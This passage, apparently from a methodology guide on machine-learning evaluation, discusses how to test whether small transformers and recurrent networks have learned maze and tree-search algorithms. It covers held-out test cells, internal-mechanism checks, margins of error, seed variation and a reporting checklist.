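The retrained networks got better at mazes with loops but worse at larger mazes. DT-Net solved larger mazes perfectly when it had trained without loops, but did worse on them as the training mazes gained more loops. Knutson and colleagues suggest that training with loops led the network to learn a different method, but they could not match its answers to any known algorithm. Testing only on loops or only on size would have missed this trade-off.

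PI-Net's internal state always settled down, but DT-Net's usually ended up alternating between two states, even on mazes it solved. DT-Net was still more accurate than PI-Net on large mazes, so whether a network settles is poor evidence of whether it has learned an algorithm.

### Checking a mechanism on held-out inputs

Test scores can't distinguish two methods that give the same answers, such as searching from the start and searching back from the goal, but evidence from inside the model can. Brinkmann and colleagues used such evidence to show that their six-layer tree model searches back from the goal, climbing one edge in each layer after the first. The components that do this, which they call deduction heads, find the edge leading into the current node and copy the node it comes from.

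The model has two other mechanisms for longer paths:

- **Joining partial routes.** While the main search climbs from the goal, other token positions climb from other nodes. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. They hold information that the task no longer needs, such as separators, so they are free to store partial routes. Replacing their contents with those from another tree made no difference on paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but it had a large effect on longer paths.
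- **Avoiding leaves.** Each edge in the prompt raises the score of its parent node and lowers the score of its child, except that edges leaving the current node are ignored. A leaf has no children, so its score falls. A child of the current node that has children of its own gets a higher score.

The swapping test described in the introduction gave different results on these longer paths. Replacing the outputs of the first four layers still did little harm, but replacing those of the last two made the model give wrong answers with high confidence. A researcher who had tested only paths of up to five edges might have concluded that the model only climbs from the goal.

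Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on shuffled edge lists but analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. Order matters because a token can use only the edges that come before it. They report preliminary signs that other orders produce similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

Their account also makes a prediction for a tree whose root has two chains, one of seven edges and one of eight, with the goal at the end of either one. This tree uses all 16 nodes. Moving five steps up from the goal doesn't reach the root's child, and avoiding leaves doesn't help because neither of the root's children is a leaf. A model with only those two mechanisms would have to guess and would choose the right first move about half the time. A score well above 50% would show that the model can join partial routes. A random test set would rarely include such a tree.

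### Better generalization without a new mechanism

A higher score on held-out inputs does not always mean that the mechanism has changed. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (*Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, 2025) trained three 124-million-parameter models on 4 × 4 grids with random node names. Each model had to infer the grid from a written walk that gave node names and compass directions.

The first model trained on random walks and only had to predict a valid next step. The second trained on shortest paths, each preceded by a walk that visited every node exactly once. The third was a copy of the second, fine-tuned on shortest paths preceded by random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

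On 5 × 5 grids, the random-walk model gave a valid next step 98.3% of the time. This score is not directly comparable with those of the other two models because the random-walk model did not have to plan. One test of the shortest-path models used routes straight across the 5 × 5 grid, which take four moves in the same direction. No shortest path on a 4 × 4 grid contains four such moves, but the total distance was within the training range. The second model solved 3.6% of these queries and the fine-tuned model solved 78%. Across all queries, the fine-tuned model scored 42% on 5 × 5 grids and 17% on 6 × 6 grids, compared with more than 97% on grids of the training size.

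Baumgartner and colleagues then erased the internal state at all the earlier direction tokens, at the input to one layer at a time, and measured accuracy. The random-walk model failed when they did this in early layers (except on simple back-and-forth walks), but was unaffected from layer 8 onwards, apparently because it had already combined the directions into something like a map. Both shortest-path models depended on the direction tokens in every layer. Fine-tuning had raised the score from 3.6% to 78% without changing this dependence.

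That is good evidence that fine-tuning did not give the model a map like the random-walk model's. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm stayed the same, since two different algorithms could both need the direction tokens. Baumgartner and colleagues do not report this experiment's results separately for 5 × 5 grids, where a change of mechanism would matter most.

Conversely, a model can fail on inputs where its internal mechanism still works. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found internal features that each represent one open passage in a maze. One of their models, which used learned position codes, failed whenever a prompt listed more passages than in training. But when they switched on the feature for an extra passage without lengthening the prompt, in 35% of cases the model behaved as if that passage were open. Its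 failure on longer prompts was therefore at least partly a problem with reading the input.

The most convincing check is to repeat the original intervention on every held-out test set. A less demanding check is to search for the important components again on new data and measure how many are the same. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for image classifiers, dividing the number of components in both sets by the number in at least one. If 20 components matter on training-like inputs, 18 on held-out ones, and 15 on both, the overlap is 15/23, or 65%. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) calls an overlap below a chosen threshold "circuit drift".

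Search methods are noisy, so a designer needs to know the overlap between two samples of training-like inputs before calling an overlap of 65% low. A high overlap is also limited evidence, because the same components can do something different on new inputs.

### A worked design for shortest paths in mazes

The following experiment tests whether a small transformer has learned a shortest-path algorithm. The prompt lists the open passages of a maze in random order, followed by the start and goal, and the model writes the route cell by cell.

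All the mazes have 6 × 6 cells, so size, cell names and prompt length barely change. The training set has these ranges:

- Routes have 4 to 10 steps.
- Side passages are at most 10 cells deep, measured from the route.
- Starts have one to four exits.
- Nine-tenths of the mazes have no loops, and the rest have one extra passage, which creates one loop.

The loops make it fair to expect the model to compare routes, but they are rare enough that dead-end filling still solves at least 90% of the training mazes.

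There are five test cells, meaning sets of test mazes that each combine particular properties:

- **A: New mazes.** These come from the training generator, with all eight rotations and reflections of each maze on one side of the split.
- **B: Wrong way.** These have no loops, at least two exits at the start, and a route that first leads away from the goal.
- **C: Two routes.** A loop offers a short way and a long way, and the long way looks better at first because its first cell is closer to the goal.
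- **D: Deep dead ends.** Routes have 4 to 10 steps, but at least one side passage is 14 to 18 cells deep.
- **E: Long routes.** Routes have 14 to 18 steps, but side passages are at most 10 cells deep.

Cells D and E have no loops. Apart from the properties listed, every cell keeps to the training ranges.

The designer writes each candidate method as a program. Dead-end filling and limited search use greedy movement at any fork they can't resolve. In cells B to E, the generator discards every maze that nearest neighbour, the degree rule or greedy movement solves. It also discards mazes in C that dead-end filling solves, mazes in D that ten rounds of filling solve, and mazes in E that a ten-step search solves. This makes most of the predictions exact:

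| Method | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbour, degree rule or greedy movement | Run the program | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dead-end filling, up to 10 rounds | 90% or more | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Dead-end filling, no limit | 90% or more | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Breadth-first search, up to 10 steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
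| Breadth-first search, no limit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cells D and E require no more lookahead than training did, because at any fork either the goal or the end of the side passage is at most 10 steps away. A model that can both rule out a wrong branch and find the goal should pass both cells. A model that does only one of these should fail one cell, and the cell it fails shows which method it depends on.

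Breadth-first search from the start and a search back from the goal would both score perfectly on all five cells, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network. A network can also combine methods, as Ye and colleagues' models did, and its scores may then not match any row. In that case, its individual answers can be used to work out which method it follows on which mazes.

A model might fail on cell C simply because loops are rare in training, so this cell needs a control. For each maze in C, the designer closes one passage on the short way, so the long way becomes the only route. The long way must also have a length of at most 10. Dead-end filling takes the long way in both mazes, which is wrong in the original and right in the altered one. If the model writes the same route for both, that is strong evidence that it doesn't compare lengths.

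*From Pixels to BFS* (2026), a benchmark of mazes shown as pictures, uses matched pairs in a similar way. In six of its pairs, both mazes come from the same random seed, but only one has traps. Pairing is a good idea, but with six mazes of each kind, the margin of error is up to 40 percentage points.

Once the results on 6 × 6 mazes are clear, the designer can rebuild the same five cells with 10 × 10 mazes, using the controls for names, positions and prompt length described in the section on size.

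### Sample size, seeds and scoring

With *n* test mazes and an accuracy of *p*, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For 1,000 mazes per cell, this is 3.1 percentage points at an accuracy of 50%, 1.9 at 90% and 0.6 at 99%. The formula gives zero at 100%, but a model that solves all 1,000 mazes could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%. These margins are easily small enough to separate predictions of 0% and 100%.

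Trained networks also make occasional errors, so the designer should decide in advance what accuracy counts as a match, such as at least 95% when the predicted accuracy is 100%. Cell E needs a lower threshold, which the designer can calculate from the constant-error baseline. Under that baseline, a model that scores 97% on seven-step routes would score about 93% on 16-step routes.

The margin of error does not cover differences between training runs, which can be much larger. Hoover and colleagues used the published code of *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) to train models on the same loop-free mazes with three random seeds. The three runs solved 100%, 99.6% and 0% of the test mazes, so their average of about 67% is not close to any single result. If 30% of runs learn a different method, there is a 17% chance of not seeing it in five runs and a 3% chance in ten. Ten seeds is a reasonable number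 for models this small, and the results table should have a row for each seed.

A maze answer should count as correct if it starts at the start, ends at the goal, uses only open passages and has as many steps as a shortest path. Comparing it with one stored solution can mark many correct answers wrong. A popular set called Maze-Hard stores one path per maze, chosen by a search that tries down, left, right and up in that order. Hoover and colleagues found at least 512 shortest paths in every maze they checked in part of its training set. A model that chose among these paths at random would match the stored one at most 0.2% of the time, even though all its answers would be correct. *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) reports that some Maze-Hard mazes have as many as 10<sup>10</sup> shortest paths.

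Mazes with a single shortest path avoid the problem, and *Equilibrium Reasoners* built a set of them for this purpose. But if the generator produces only loop-free mazes, the test can no longer distinguish dead-end filling from search.

### Reporting checklist

A paper that uses this design should report:

- How it found copies, and how many distinct mazes each cell contains. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) removes repeated layouts before the split and ignores the start and goal, so each layout stays on one side. This is a good rule, though it should also cover rotations and reflections.
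- The range and distribution of every property in training and in each cell, including route length, depth of side passages, loops and exits at the start. Properties that never vary in training need a separate list.
- The generator for each cell, its rules for discarding mazes, and the share it discarded.
- The predictions and thresholds, with the date on which the designer fixed them.
- The code for each candidate method and its actual score on each cell.
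- The number of layers and loops, and the scores of a reference model with the same architecture that also trained on deep dead ends and long routes.
- The rule for choosing a checkpoint, which must not use the scores on cells B to E.
- The number of correct answers for every seed and cell, as well as the averages.
- The scoring rule, and how many wrong answers were valid but too long, stopped early or went through a wall.
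- How often the model gave the same wrong answer as each candidate method.
- Which inputs each internal experiment used, and its results on each of the five cells.
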